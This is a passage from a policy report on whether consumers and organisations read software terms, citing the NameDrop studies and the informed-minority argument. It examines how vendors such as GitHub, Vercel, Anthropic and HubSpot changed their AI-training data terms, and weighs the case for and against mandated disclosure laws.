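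Records of page visits show what people open, but not what they would agree to without noticing. To find that out, Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch invented a social network called NameDrop and asked 543 students to join it (*The Biggest Lie on the Internet*, 2016). According to CIO's *Goodbye, firstborn children*, the students came from a large communication class at an eastern US university, and the researchers told them that the university was working with NameDrop and wanted them to evaluate the site before launch.

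NameDrop's sign-up page offered a "quick join" option that accepted the privacy policy without opening it, and 74% of the students chose it. The rest spent an average of 73 seconds on the policy, which would take about half an hour to read. NameDrop then showed everyone its terms of service, which would take 15 to 17 minutes to read, and the students spent an average of 51 seconds on them. Overall, 97% agreed to the privacy policy and 93% to the terms.

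Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch put two trick clauses in the terms. One said that NameDrop would share users' data with the US National Security Agency and with employers, and the other required users to give up their first-born child as payment. The researchers report that 98% of the students missed them. Sovern, writing on a consumer-law blog, notes that nine of the 543 raised a concern about the first-born clause.

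In 2017 the researchers repeated the experiment with 500 American adults aged 50 to 86, a group that says in surveys that it cares about online privacy. *Older Adults and "the Biggest Lie on the Internet"* (Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch, 2022) reports that 77.6% skipped the privacy policy. The 112 people who opened it spent a median of 24 seconds on its 7,727 words. The average was 70 seconds because a few people spent much longer. Only five of the 500 spent at least five minutes on it.

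The trap clauses for this group let NameDrop switch on the user's camera and microphone at any time without further notice, let it share data with intelligence agencies and with companies that decide who gets jobs and loans, and required the user to give it a kidney. Just over 91% accepted the privacy policy, which contained the first two clauses, and 83% accepted the terms, which contained the third. When the researchers asked participants to describe any concerns, four people mentioned the kidney, one mentioned the camera and nobody mentioned the intelligence agencies.

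The share of people who "missed" the traps is less reliable than the reading times. The researchers inferred it from answers to an open question, and someone who spotted the kidney clause may have taken it for a joke and not mentioned it. Of the older participants, 83 rejected the terms, many more than the four who mentioned the clause. The social network was also fictitious, so participants had nothing real at stake, although being in a university study might equally have made them more careful than usual. The reading times don't depend on what participants wrote, and they were too short for much reading.

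In the older group, before the researchers removed unclear answers, 48% of participants said they often or sometimes accept terms without reading them, but nearly 78% had just done so. Participants also reported spending more than 16 minutes on the privacy policies of Facebook and Instagram when they joined, while those who opened NameDrop's policy spent little more than a minute on it. Surveys of managers therefore probably overstate how often companies review their software contracts.

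The students called the policies long, complicated and boring, and said they were in a hurry to start using the site. In a submission to Canada's privacy commissioner, also titled *The Biggest Lie on the Internet*, Obar (2016) concluded that the length and complexity of policies are only part of the problem, because people see a policy as an obstacle to what they came to do. He suggested support services like those that help people file their taxes. An employee who needs a planning tool by Friday is in much the same position as the students, except that the data at risk belongs to the employer.

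### What it would cost to read everything

Reading the terms properly takes a lot of time. *Unpacking "the Biggest Lie on the Internet"* (Obar, 2022) measured the length of the terms of service and privacy policies of 70 digital services. Reading both documents would take an hour or more for 57 of the services, and at least two hours for 34. The longest, from the Canadian telecoms company TELUS, totalled 123,049 words and would take more than ten hours to read.

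If a firm uses 100 services whose terms vary in length as Obar's do, about 49 of them would take at least two hours each to read, and another 33 would take between one and two. Even if the remaining 18 took no time at all, a first reading would take at least 49 × 2 + 33 × 1 ≈ 130 hours, or more than three working weeks.

The estimate depends on reading speed. Obar's figure for TELUS implies about 200 words a minute, which is realistic for legal text. At 250 words a minute, the minimum drops to a little over 100 hours. The estimate also depends on business software having terms as long as those of Obar's 70 services, which may not be true. Business products often add a data processing addendum and separate AI terms, as Atlassian's do, but their privacy policies may be shorter.

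Vendors also change their terms. If all 100 vendors revised their main agreements about twice a year, as Atlassian has, and comparing each new version with the old one took fifteen minutes, the firm would spend another 50 hours a year on this. Checking changes to linked documents would take more time.

The benefit of reading any one contract is usually small. Anyone can open a licence with a click or two, so Bakos and colleagues conclude that the obstacle is the effort of reading and understanding it. Marotta-Wurgler (2011) puts more weight on how little buyers expect to gain. The two explanations are compatible. The median retailer in her sample sold its typical product for $49, and an hour of a manager's time can easily cost more than that. If the vendor will not negotiate, the firm may be unable to act on what the manager learns. For a single cheap product, not reading is often sensible,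 but a firm that does the same for 100 services has no idea what it has agreed to.

A firm that cares only about data use can search each document for "train", "improve" and "machine learning" in a few minutes instead of reading everything. This is much better than not checking, and a busy lawyer would probably do the same. But the searcher must first find the right document and then recognise vaguer wordings that may also cover training.

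### From consumers to organisations

Almost all of this evidence concerns individuals acting for themselves. Bakos and colleagues used a panel of households, which probably missed people buying software at work, and 68% of the products in Marotta-Wurgler's sample were for consumers or home offices. NameDrop was a social network. But many organisations now accept software terms too. IE University's *The DMA Meets the Cloud* (2026) reports that 52.7% of EU enterprises paid for cloud services in 2025, up more than seven percentage points in two years.

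There are good reasons to expect organisations to read more than households do. The American Law Institute's drafters thought so, and suggested that disclosure might help business buyers even if consumers ignored it. Larger organisations have lawyers and purchasing staff whose job includes reading contracts, and they have more to lose, since a bad term may expose a whole customer database rather than just one person's photographs. Reading also takes them less time per employee. In the example above, 130 hours of reading comes to about sixteen minutes per employee in a firm of 500. A ten-person consultancy with 30 services would need 39 hours, or nearly four hours per employee, and it has nobody whose job this is.

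Direct evidence is scarce, and none of it measures how often organisations open the terms they accept. Research on negotiated contracts comes closest to describing careful buyers. ITPro's *Cloud contracts need more flexibility* reports on in-depth interviews that the Cloud Legal Project at Queen Mary, University of London, held with cloud providers, their customers and law firms. The researchers found that standard terms often favour the provider, that many may be invalid or unenforceable in some countries, and that providers often overlook their customers' regulatory obligations. Customers who raise such objections have evidently read the contract. But customers who had not read their terms would have had little to say about them, and interviews with a selected group can't show what share of all customers the careful readers represent.

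Baker McKenzie's *Cloud Survey 2019* (2019) has a similar limitation. The law firm surveyed its own clients and members of partner organisations, including a professional association for contract managers. Just over half the respondents were lawyers and about a fifth worked in procurement. The survey shows that some organisations have specialists who deal with cloud contracts, but not how many contracts reach them, because it didn't survey the people who click to accept the terms.

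The European Commission published its *Study on the economic detriment to SMEs from unfair and unbalanced cloud computing contracts* in 2019. According to the Commission's *Studies on cloud computing contracts*, the consultancy Ernst and Young examined how small and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs) used cloud services in 2016 and 2017, which contract problems they met most often, and what those problems cost them and the wider economy. In *The EU wants to protect SMEs from unfair and unbalanced cloud computing*, the European DIGITAL SME Alliance invited firms that had recently had trouble to fill in the survey. Its examples included lost data, unexpected fees for moving data elsewhere, and terms that were unclear or that the provider had changed on its own.

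The Commission evidently thought cloud contracts harmed small firms enough to justify measuring the harm. But harm from a contract is weak evidence about whether a firm read it. A firm may have read a term, disliked it and signed because every provider had the same one. The replies also came from an open invitation to firms with complaints, so they can't show how common the problems are.

Datacentre Solutions' *CIF research reveals cloud contract blind spot, says APM Group* reports a 2013 survey in which the Cloud Industry Forum, a British trade body, polled 250 senior IT and business decision-makers. Only one in five cloud users were concerned about contractual liability for service levels, meaning what the provider owes if the service fails. This is discouraging because the respondents were senior people answering about their own organisations, but it is weak evidence about whether buyers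 read the terms. The respondents may have read the terms and been satisfied with them, and the comments on the survey came from the APM Group, the forum's certification partner, which recommended the forum's own code of practice as the solution.

There seems to be no comparable research on whether schools and public bodies read the terms. A ministry or city that buys software by formal tender has to show an official the contract at least once, but a teacher who signs a class up for a free app accepts its terms the same way the students in the NameDrop study did. Schools can't count on the vendor to make up for this, since Atlassian's exemption for government bodies doesn't cover them.

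How well even good lawyers can protect an organisation depends on the share of accepted terms that reach them. A purchasing department might review every contract above a certain value and still miss free trials, new features and personal accounts. In each case the employee saves the time it would take to read the terms while the employer bears the risk, so employees have even less reason to read them than people buying for themselves.

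So the household figures don't apply directly to organisations. For a large firm's main contracts, one or two readers in 1,000 is surely far too low. For tools that employees pick up on their own, it may be about right, since the same people are accepting terms in the same way. Small firms probably behave more like households than like large firms, but this is a judgement based on their resources, and nobody has tested it.

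### Lawyers' duty to read

Some professions leave their members less choice about reading the terms. In July 2024 the American Bar Association, the main national body for US lawyers, issued Formal Opinion 512 on generative AI. The opinion applies the association's model rules of professional conduct, which states use as the basis for their own binding rules, so it is influential but is not law.

The ABA's ethics opinion on generative AI applies a lawyer's duty of confidentiality to whatever the lawyer types into an AI tool. According to LawSites' *In First Ethics Ruling on Gen AI, ABA Says Lawyers Must Have* (2024), lawyers must assess the risk of disclosing client information and make sure the tool protects it adequately, and the opinion advises them to review the tool's terms of use and privacy policy thoroughly. *ABA Addresses Lawyer Generative AI Use*, by the law firm Mitchell Williams,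 adds that lawyers should read and understand these documents and any related contract terms.

The opinion is stricter about "self-learning" tools, which, roughly, keep learning from what users type. As quoted in Zuva's *ABA Formal Opinion 512*, it requires a lawyer to get a client's informed consent before putting information about the client's case into such a tool, because the tool's output could reveal that information to others. A standard paragraph in the firm's engagement letter is not enough. The lawyer therefore has to find out whether the vendor trains on what users type, which the summaries required in Europe and California mostly don't show.

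For a law firm, a duty of this kind makes ignoring a data-use term a possible breach of professional rules as well as a commercial risk, and the lawyer who didn't read the term is personally responsible. No one seems to have published a count of how many lawyers comply. Legal training alone doesn't appear to make people read terms. A 2006 survey that Bakos and colleagues cite covered 92 students taking contract law at Cornell, who were buying for themselves and had no client to protect. Only 4% said that they generally read standard contracts online, although many said they might, depending on the vendor, the price or the term.

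Few of the other adopters in this report have an equivalent duty to look for a training clause, and a lawyer may have to meet that duty more than once. A client consents based on the terms at the time. If the vendor later changes them and the firm keeps using the tool, the lawyer may be using the client's information in a way the client never agreed to.

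## Whether a few careful readers protect everyone else

Hardly anyone reads software terms, but that would matter much less if the few who do forced vendors to treat everyone well. Lawyers and economists call these few the informed minority. According to Bakos and colleagues, both academics and American courts have relied on this idea. In 1996 Judge Frank Easterbrook enforced a licence that came inside a software box, reasoning that competition among vendors protects buyers and that judges need not revise the contract. If that is right, a disclosure law could protect an adopter that never saw the notice, as long as enough other customers did.

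### The argument of Schwartz and Wilde

Alan Schwartz, a law professor, and Louis Wilde, an economist, gave the argument its best-known form in *Intervening in Markets on the Basis of Imperfect Information* (1979). They thought lawmakers should ask whether sellers had to compete for the consumers who knew enough to choose well. Lawmakers at the time tended to ask instead whether the typical consumer knew enough. A shopper who compares three stores helps the shopper who walks into the nearest one, because each store charges both of them the same price.

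For contract terms, the argument assumes that enough buyers read the terms, that these buyers go elsewhere if the terms are bad, that they want roughly what other buyers want, and that the seller cannot tell them from non-readers. If the seller could tell, it would offer good terms to the readers and keep the bad ones for everyone else. Schwartz and Wilde thought this last assumption usually held in mass sales, where studying each customer and drafting several contracts would cost more than it earned.

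Politicians had given no justification for their estimates of how many careful buyers are enough to protect the rest. One US senator said that 10% of borrowers could police the credit market, and a national commission put the share at between a third and a half. Schwartz and Wilde worked out an example using electric clothes dryers. Suppose that each dryer costs a store $200 and that the store needs another $200 per sale to cover its fixed costs, so the competitive price is $400. Buyers will pay at most $500. A store that raises its price to $500 earns $300 per sale above the cost of the dryer instead of $200, so it breaks even with two-thirds as many customers. It loses every customer who also visits another store, so the increase loses money if more than a third of buyers compare prices. Surveys suggested that at least 35% of people buying such appliances compared prices.

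The well-known one-third figure is therefore the share of buyers who compare dryer prices, and it depends on the costs in the example. If buyers would pay up to $600, half of them would have to compare prices.

Schwartz and Wilde were cautious about extending the result to fine print, because shoppers who compare prices may not make the extra effort to read the terms. They proposed presuming that sellers were exploiting buyers if nearly all sellers used a clause and hid it in obscure legal language, and more than a third of the shoppers who compared prices ignored terms. Only one or two in every 1,000 software shoppers read the licence, so software licences would far exceed that threshold. It's less clear that the test would apply to training clauses, since some vendors rule training out.

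Buyers often discover a bad product by using it, and then they leave. Economists distinguish this from qualities that buyers can't judge even afterwards, such as whether a car really needed the repair a garage carried out. Schwartz and Wilde note that no model of this kind covers such qualities. Training on customers' files is one of them. A customer whose support tickets went into a shared model sees no difference in the product, so people who didn't read the clause don't find out by using it.

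### What a vendor loses when its readers leave

Suppose a vendor earns $100 a year from each customer and is considering a clause that would let it train on their data. A fraction *r* of customers reads the clause and leaves. The right to train is worth *v* dollars a year for each customer who stays. Per customer at the start, the vendor loses 100*r* and gains *v*(1 − *r*), so the clause pays when

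*v* > 100*r* / (1 − *r*).

| Share of customers who read and leave | The clause pays if the data right is worth more than |
|---|---|
| 0.2% | $0.20 per remaining customer |
| 1% | $1.01 |
| 5% | $5.26 |
| 10% | $11.11 |
| 20% | $25.00 |
| One third | $50.00 |

The first row overstates the informed minority's effect, because it assumes that everyone who opens a licence understands it and walks away. Even so, the vendor needs to gain only 20 cents a year from each remaining customer's data. Vendors don't publish what the data is worth to them, but GitHub, the code-hosting company owned by Microsoft, says its coding assistant improved when it trained on the interactions of Microsoft employees, who then accepted more of its suggestions. A vendor with AI products to improve would probably value the data at more than 20 cents, though one with no use for the data might not bother with the clause.

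Bakos and colleagues did a similar calculation for a real contract term, a year of software maintenance and support. They looked up the price of such support for 520 products from 42 companies and took the median, 20% of the product's price, as a rough measure of what it would cost a seller to include. For a seller with 1,000 customers paying $100 each, including support would cost $20,000. Refusing would cost $100 or $200 even if every reader left, so the seller would do better to refuse. Including support would pay for itself only if about 200 of the 1,000 customers would otherwise read the terms and leave, some 200 times the share that Bakos and colleagues observed opening a licence.

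The price of support is an unreliable guide to its cost, as Bakos and colleagues admit, because a seller may face little competition in supporting its own product. Support is also one of the more expensive things a seller can promise. Giving up the right to train on customers' data costs a vendor only what the data is worth, so readers might win that concession more easily. But Bakos and colleagues estimate that readers could win only terms that cost the seller up to between 0.1% and 0.17% of the price.

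Marotta-Wurgler, one of the co-authors, told an interviewer for NYU Law's *Focusing on the Fine Print* that the informed-minority argument "doesn't appear to hold water" in this market, but left open that it might in others. Bakos and colleagues cite some contrary evidence from studies of product warranties and online contracts. Sellers in those studies offered better terms than they would need to if no buyer ever noticed, so something must restrain them at least a little.

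Careful readers may have a better chance of protecting other customers in business software than in many other markets, because customers there differ so much in size. Suppose the readers are still only 0.2% of customers, but each is a large company that brings the vendor $50,000 a year instead of $100. The clause is then profitable only if the data right is worth more than about $100 per remaining customer, instead of about $0.20. Schwartz and Wilde suggested in a footnote that lawmakers could worry less about business markets because many firms employ specialists to shop for them. A bank's purchasing department might therefore protect a ten-person consultancy that uses the same product, provided that the vendor has to offer both the same terms.

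### Readers who stay

The calculation also assumes that readers leave, but often they don't have to, because the vendor lets them opt out of training and keep the product. The vendor then still earns $100 from each reader and loses only that reader's data, so the clause is profitable whenever the other customers' data is worth anything to the vendor.

An opt-out also separates customers who read the terms from those who don't, without the vendor having to know who reads. Schwartz and Wilde considered whether a shop could sort its customers by putting good and poor versions of a product on the same shelf and letting the experts pick out the good ones. They thought it would fail. Suppose there are 100 customers, half of them experts, and 100 items, half of them good. All 50 experts want the good items, but about 25 of the other customers also pick them by luck. The shop runs short, and the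 experts go elsewhere unless it stocks more of the good version. With a software setting, nobody gets the better terms by luck, and the vendor can't run out of them.

Careful readers may benefit when other people don't read the terms. GitHub promises people who refuse training that they can still use all its AI features, so they get a model improved by everyone else's code without contributing their own. HubSpot also says that refusing training does not restrict access to its AI features. Such a customer might prefer to keep the default, whereas the informed-minority argument depends on careful readers wanting it changed. Many readers complain on other people's behalf, but the vendor's sales would give it no reason to change the default.

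### Better terms for bigger customers

AI vendors also routinely separate customers by plan tier, as with Atlassian's tiers, described earlier. The table shows how three other vendors divided their customers when they changed their training terms.

| | Trains unless the customer refuses | Trains only if the customer agrees | Change does not apply |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub Copilot, April 2026 | Free, Pro, Pro+ | None | Business, Enterprise |
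| Vercel, March 2026 | Hobby, trial Pro | Paid Pro | Enterprise |
| Claude, September 2025 | Free, Pro, Max | None | Claude for Work and other commercial services |

In *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service*, published on 25 March 2026, GitHub announced that from 24 April it would train on what individual subscribers type into Copilot, its coding assistant, along with Copilot's answers and the surrounding code. GitHub does not train on private code that is only stored, but if a subscriber works on that code with Copilot, it may use the parts Copilot processes. It may share the data with Microsoft, but not with outside AI developers for their own training. Subscribers can refuse, which stops collection from that point on.

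GitHub calls the affected accounts "individual consumer accounts", although people who pay for Pro or Pro+ may be freelancers or founders of small companies. Customers with lawyers are mostly on other plans. Washington State University, for example, responded to the change in its *GitHub Copilot Interaction Data Usage Policy* by reminding staff that they may use Copilot on university code only through the university's own Business or Enterprise licences. Anyone who wants to use a personal plan must turn off training and get written approval first. The university read the notice and protected itself, but that gave GitHub no reason to change the terms for freelancers.

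Vercel, which hosts websites and web applications, gave small paying customers more protection. According to *Updates to Terms of Service*, it does not train on a paid Pro customer's data unless the customer agrees. On the free Hobby plan, it may use customers' code and their chats with its AI agent to improve its own models, and may pass them to outside AI developers, unless the customer refuses. Customers who refused by 31 March 2026 kept their data out entirely. Vercel warns those who refuse later that it can't take back what it has already shared. A company trying out the Pro plan gets the Hobby default, so it is most exposed while still deciding whether to buy. Hobby and Pro customers can't refuse Vercel's use of their data to develop its products in ways that don't involve training. Vercel doesn't use Enterprise customers' data this way.

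Wheeler (2025) explains in *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage* that Anthropic previously trained on consumers' chats only if they had switched the setting on. Under its August 2025 change, from 25 September Anthropic would train on their chats unless they switched the setting off. Even if they switch it off, Anthropic may still process chats that it flags for safety review or that they send as feedback.

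Schwartz and Wilde acknowledged that if sellers could treat buyers differently according to how much they know, the benefit to everyone else "would vanish". Vendors can use a customer's plan as a rough proxy for knowledge, because large organisations are more likely to have staff who read contracts and tend to buy the top plans. None of the three vendors has said that it spares these customers because they read. It may be because they handle regulated data, negotiate their own contracts or would sue. Whatever the explanation, the customers best able to object to the terms have little reason to do so.

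A defender of tiers could reply that people on free plans provide data instead of paying money. Schwartz and Wilde expected sellers to offer different qualities at different prices, and saw no problem as long as enough shoppers compared prices within each quality. This is a fair defence of Vercel's free plan, at least for customers who know they are exchanging data for the service. It is weaker for Copilot Pro+, whose subscribers provide data as well as paying for the plan.

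Careful readers may still protect other customers on the same business plan. A small firm that buys Copilot Business gets the same exclusion from training as a bank that buys it, even if the small firm never reads the terms. For a small adopter, choosing the right plan and making sure that staff use it may matter more than studying the terms, though it does need to know that the plans differ.

### HubSpot's reversal of July 2026

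One vendor, HubSpot, did back down. It sells customer relationship management software, which companies use to keep records of their customers and sales prospects. On 1 July 2026 it changed five legal documents to prepare for Contact Discovery, a feature planned for 4 August that would help sales teams find new people to contact. PPC Land (2026) gives the fullest account.

HubSpot argued that sales teams waste time on outdated lists of people who have changed jobs or whose email addresses no longer work. Its solution was a shared dataset drawn partly from customers' own records. The dataset would include business-card details (name, job title, employer and work email address) and signals about whether emails to that address get through. HubSpot promised to leave out notes, deals, call recordings and custom fields. Customers who took part would get more accurate data and would never pay for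 a contact they already had.

HubSpot enrolled customers by default if they used its enrichment tools, which fill in missing details about a contact. According to The Information, it told them by email that it would collect the data unless they cut off access themselves, and that it might share business contact details with other customers.

The process for refusing was confusing. PPC Land describes two settings, one for enrichment and one for training HubSpot's AI models, while CXM's *HubSpot's Controversial New Customer Data Sharing Deal Didn't Survive the Week* (2026) describes three. On HubSpot's community forum, a customer asked six questions about how the settings worked together, including whether turning off model training would also stop the sharing and whether a refusal would cover data HubSpot had already collected. Only six people took part in the thread, and HubSpot withdrew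 the terms before anyone from the company answered the questions.

The main protest was on LinkedIn. The Next Web's *HubSpot tried to feed its AI with customer data* describes sales managers and operations staff joining in, some threatening to switch providers. CX Today's *We Made a Mistake* identifies two main complaints: that HubSpot might pass contacts its customers had worked to collect to their direct competitors, and that many customers wouldn't notice they were taking part. The news site Salesforce Ben reports that HubSpot's co-founder Dharmesh Shah replied to one critic's post, "Sorry. You are right".

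On 5 July, four days after the change, HubSpot's product and technology chief, Duncan Lennox, announced that the company would not go ahead with the new terms. He promised to make the enrichment settings clearer and said any future enrichment feature using customers' data would be "fully and transparently opt-in". He also promised to give customers early notice, through several channels, of future changes affecting their data. He gave no new date for Contact Discovery.

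The retraction did not end training. The Stack's *We made a mistake* describes the July change as enrolling everyone in both AI model training and data sharing, which would suggest that HubSpot withdrew both. PPC Land's more detailed account treats the training setting as separate and reports that it stayed as it had been before 1 July. The later terms support PPC Land's account. ConductAtlas' *Change record* (2026), a log of contract changes with some machine-written summaries, notes that under the July terms HubSpot could train on customer data unless the customer refused in the account settings. A further entry records that on 27 August HubSpot moved its model-training practices into their own subsection. ConductAtlas is not a strong source, but its record is consistent with Lennox's promises, because he promised opt-in only for new enrichment features. The customers who protested stopped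 HubSpot from passing their contacts to competitors, but HubSpot apparently remained free to train on their data by default.

### Why this protest succeeded

HubSpot's customers had three advantages. The email reached people who would never have opened the terms, and it explained the default and the sharing in plain words. Many customers worked in sales and marketing, were already on LinkedIn, and knew how to get attention there. The harm was also easy to grasp, since a sales manager doesn't need to understand machine learning to be angry that a rival might get her contact list.

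Other vendors' customers had some of the same advantages but did not stop the changes. Anthropic emailed its users about the 2025 change and went ahead. GitHub's users are at least as well connected as HubSpot's, and Doolpa's *GitHub Begins Training Copilot on Free and Pro User Data (April 2026)* (2026) describes the reaction on the developer forums Hacker News and Reddit as overwhelmingly negative, but GitHub started training on 24 April as planned. Atlassian gave four months' notice and also kept to its date.

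The type of harm is probably part of the explanation. Training on a programmer's code may improve the suggestions that strangers receive, but nobody can identify which line came from her. HubSpot, by contrast, proposed to hand over names and email addresses.

Who was affected may also be part of the explanation. GitHub had already excluded its Business and Enterprise customers, so the people complaining were mostly individuals on cheaper plans. Accounts of HubSpot's change mention no exemption for top plans, so it seems to have put its largest customers in the same position as its smallest. Schwartz and Wilde had this situation in mind, and in HubSpot's case the readers' anger did help everyone else.

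HubSpot was also in a weak position. The Information reports that its shares had fallen 75% since early 2025 on fears that AI would hurt its business, and that some large customers of software firms had negotiated shorter contracts. Contact Discovery had not launched, so HubSpot gave up only a plan. With only one clear success, we can't tell which of these differences mattered most. A profitable company with few competitors might have waited for the anger to pass.

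Publicity had more effect on HubSpot than lost sales did, so the case was not quite an example of the informed minority at work. Bakos and colleagues make the same distinction in a note about Facebook. In February 2009 a consumer-protection site noticed that Facebook had changed its terms to users' disadvantage, news organisations reported the change, and Facebook revised the terms again. Publicity can work as a check even when very few people read the terms, as long as one of them has an audience.

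Careful readers deter a vendor more when they persuade other customers to leave. In the break-even calculation, if 0.2% of customers read a clause and quietly leave, the clause is profitable when the data is worth more than 20 cents per remaining customer. If each reader persuades 49 others to go too, 10% leave and the threshold rises to $11.11. A vendor that fears a protest has to consider the higher threshold, even if hardly anyone opens its terms.

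But customers rarely look for warnings about licence terms, so someone has to bring the warnings to them. Bakos and colleagues checked whether software shoppers learned about licences from 25 popular review, news and consumer sites instead of reading the licences. In 148,552 visits to software sellers, they found three shoppers who had looked at a page about licence terms on one of those sites.

A disclosure law could help even if adopters read nothing. It would give accurate information to journalists, rival vendors and groups such as Open Terms Archive, which tracks changes to online terms and published Wheeler's account of the Claude change, and they could publicise it. This is probably the best argument for disclosure, and it is strongest against famous companies. Bakos and colleagues doubted that the press would care about the terms of hundreds of lesser-known software sellers. A vendor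 that makes scheduling software for dental clinics can add a training clause without any press coverage. Its customers may know and warn one another, but only if one of them notices the change.

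## The general case against mandated disclosure

Training-data laws are a new use of an old method, mandated disclosure. American lenders have had to disclose the cost of credit since 1968, and doctors, landlords, pawnbrokers and dog breeders also have disclosure duties. The law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider reviewed the method's record across many such fields and concluded that lawmakers should give it up. Most of their examples concern consumers, patients and borrowers, so their argument may not fully apply to organisations. The EU has tried a disclosure law written for businesses, however, and its results help to show how far the argument applies to them.

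### Ben-Shahar and Schneider's argument

*The Failure of Mandated Disclosure* (Ben-Shahar and Schneider, 2010) surveys the research on whether disclosure laws work and reports that they generally fail to achieve their goals. It also reports a search of the laws of California, Michigan and Illinois, which found several hundred that require disclosure. Ben-Shahar and Schneider published the final version in a law review in 2011 and expanded it into a book, *More Than You Wanted to Know*, in 2014.

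They don't deny that information can help people, but they object to the standard package of information that a lawmaker thinks people need to choose well. The package works only if lawmakers, the disclosing companies and the recipients all get a long series of things right, much like the five conditions set out earlier. They think this happens too rarely for better drafting to fix the problem.

Lawmakers like disclosure because it seems sensible and offends almost nobody. Ben-Shahar (2014), summarising the book, notes that it suits every ideology because it bans nothing, and that companies would "rather disclose than be regulated". Such laws often pass without opposition, but writing a good one is harder. Illinois, for example, requires lenders to explain how they calculate interest when a borrower repays early, and the statute's wording includes a 71-word sentence about ratios between monthly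 balances.

Companies have reason to disclose in bulk, because leaving something out may break the law, while including too much rarely gets them into trouble. When the law is vague about what they must disclose, the cautious choice is usually to add another paragraph. Together with the vagueness that deception law encourages, these incentives may help explain why AI companies' privacy policies have grown longer without becoming clearer.

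The people who receive disclosures often can't use them. Lawmakers require disclosure because one side knows much less than the other, but that side is also less able to understand a technical notice. In The Regulatory Review's *The Failed Reign of Mandated Disclosure*, Ben-Shahar and Schneider add that decades of attempts to simplify notices have achieved little. Congress simplified its 1968 lending law in 1980, but lawmakers were making the same complaints about it after the 2008 financial crisis.

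### How notices accumulate

A notice may be short, clear and useful and still fail because it arrives with so many others. Ben-Shahar and Schneider call this the accumulation problem and distinguish it from overload, where one notice contains too much.

Their main example is the American mortgage. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal agency for consumer lending, designed a new form and tested it on borrowers, who did well with it. But in a real transaction, the borrower receives about 50 forms, which can easily exceed a hundred pages in total. Other laws require many of these forms, so no single agency can shrink the stack. Ben-Shahar compares people's attention to a shared pasture, because each lawmaker adds a disclosure without considering how much attention it takes from the others.

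Suppose an office manager at a small firm can spend two hours a month on vendors' notices and needs six minutes for each, so she reads 20. If 100 vendors each send one notice a quarter, about 33 arrive each month and she reads 60% of them. Now suppose a new law makes every vendor send a separate quarterly notice about AI training. About 67 notices then arrive each month, and she still reads 20, or 30%. If she picks them at random, she reads about ten notices about AI training and about ten fewer of the others, which might have covered a security flaw or a price rise.

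The firm might still be better off if the training notices matter more than the ones she missed. She could also do much better than chance by sorting the notices by subject. But the legislature that passed the training law would see only the ten notices she read and would have no reason to count the ten she missed.

### How disclosure can do harm

If disclosure were merely useless, an extra notice would cost little. Ben-Shahar and Schneider argue that it can also leave people worse off.

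Mandated disclosure can crowd out better rules. A legislature that has passed a disclosure law can say it has dealt with the problem, and opponents of a stricter rule can ask for more time to see whether disclosure works. One contributor to The Regulatory Review's series on the book defends disclosure but accepts that policymakers often adopt it as a political compromise without considering more effective options. The crowding-out argument is plausible but hard to prove, because nobody knows what a legislature would have done otherwise. Without AB 2013, California might have banned training without consent, or it might have passed nothing.

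Disclosure can also make bad terms easier to enforce. In general, a buyer who had a fair chance to read a contract is bound by it, even if they didn't read it. The vendor is therefore safest if it displays the clause and records the buyer's click. Another contributor to The Regulatory Review objects that the law lets companies use disclosure this way to impose terms that customers would never expect. Ben-Shahar and Schneider similarly conclude at the end of their book that disclosure alone "should not have legal consequences".

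This second harm is more worrying for adopters. The Federal Trade Commission warned about quiet changes to terms, so a law requiring every vendor to announce changes clearly would tend to put all of them on safer legal ground, including those with the worst terms. Customers who read the announcement would get a chance to act, but those who missed it could find it harder to complain afterwards.

### What the critics say

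Ryan Bubb accepts much of the book's diagnosis in his review, *TMI?*, which draws on the distinction between fast, intuitive thinking and slow, deliberate thinking. Most disclosure laws try to improve deliberate decisions, but people often decide intuitively. A notice can also be designed to push people in a particular direction, as a warning does. Bubb argues that the book's main criticism doesn't apply to notices of that kind, though he has other objections to them.

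Bubb disagrees with Ben-Shahar and Schneider about the remedy. They want lawmakers to abandon disclosure, or at least to presume against it. Bubb thinks this repeats the mistake of people who presume against any rule that limits choice, and would rather test which disclosures work. Testing is the better principle, but lawmakers in Europe and California required training-data summaries without waiting for such tests. Nobody seems to have tested since then whether the summaries change what any business customer does.

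Another law professor, Craswell, questions what should count as failure. According to *Disclosure as Distribution*, a reply to both sides, Craswell points out that a disclosure law may lead companies to behave better even if it teaches customers nothing, and that Ben-Shahar and Schneider leave this benefit out. The reply adds that incomplete success is not failure. Some people also support disclosure because they think everyone has a right to know, so they consider a notice worthwhile even if nobody uses it. That argument is about respect for persons, so it has little force when a company buys software, although it may matter to the clients whose files the company puts into it.

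The best evidence for Craswell's point comes from a third essay in The Regulatory Review's series, which lists several cases where companies improved without much response from customers:

- After a law made American water utilities disclose contaminants, large utilities reduced their total violations by 30 to 44% and the more severe health violations by 40 to 57%, although households can hardly switch to another water supply.
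- When Medicare, the public health insurer for older Americans, published ratings of dialysis centres, death rates fell at centres with poor ratings, although patient numbers did not change overall.
- Some large companies promised to cut toxic pollution by as much as 90% after a 1986 law required them to report it, even before the first reports came out.

The water figures are the most impressive. The dialysis result is weaker, at least as the essay describes it, because a centre that scores badly in one year will often do better in the next without any outside pressure. Promises to cut pollution are also weaker evidence than actual cuts. But together the cases make it hard to argue that disclosure always fails.

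These cases are hard to apply to data-use terms. In each one, the law produced a number that outsiders could compare, about something everyone agrees is bad. A training-data summary contains no such score, and a vendor can present training as a way to improve the product for all its customers, whereas a water company can't present contaminants as a benefit. HubSpot's retreat shows that embarrassment can work on a software vendor, but no disclosure law was needed to reveal the embarrassing fact.

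The essay that described disclosure as a political compromise gives further examples of success, including fuel-economy figures for cars and listed companies' financial reports. It also mentions driving licences and tax returns, but the comparison is weak because a tax return goes to an authority with trained staff and the power to act on it, while a vendor's notice goes to a customer who may have neither.

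The same contributor argues more persuasively that Ben-Shahar and Schneider illustrate their book with a picture of Apple's enormous iTunes terms, although private lawyers wrote much of that text to protect Apple and no government required it. The evidence about unread software licences has the same limitation. It shows that buyers ignore long contracts, but they might pay more attention to a short notice designed by a legislature.

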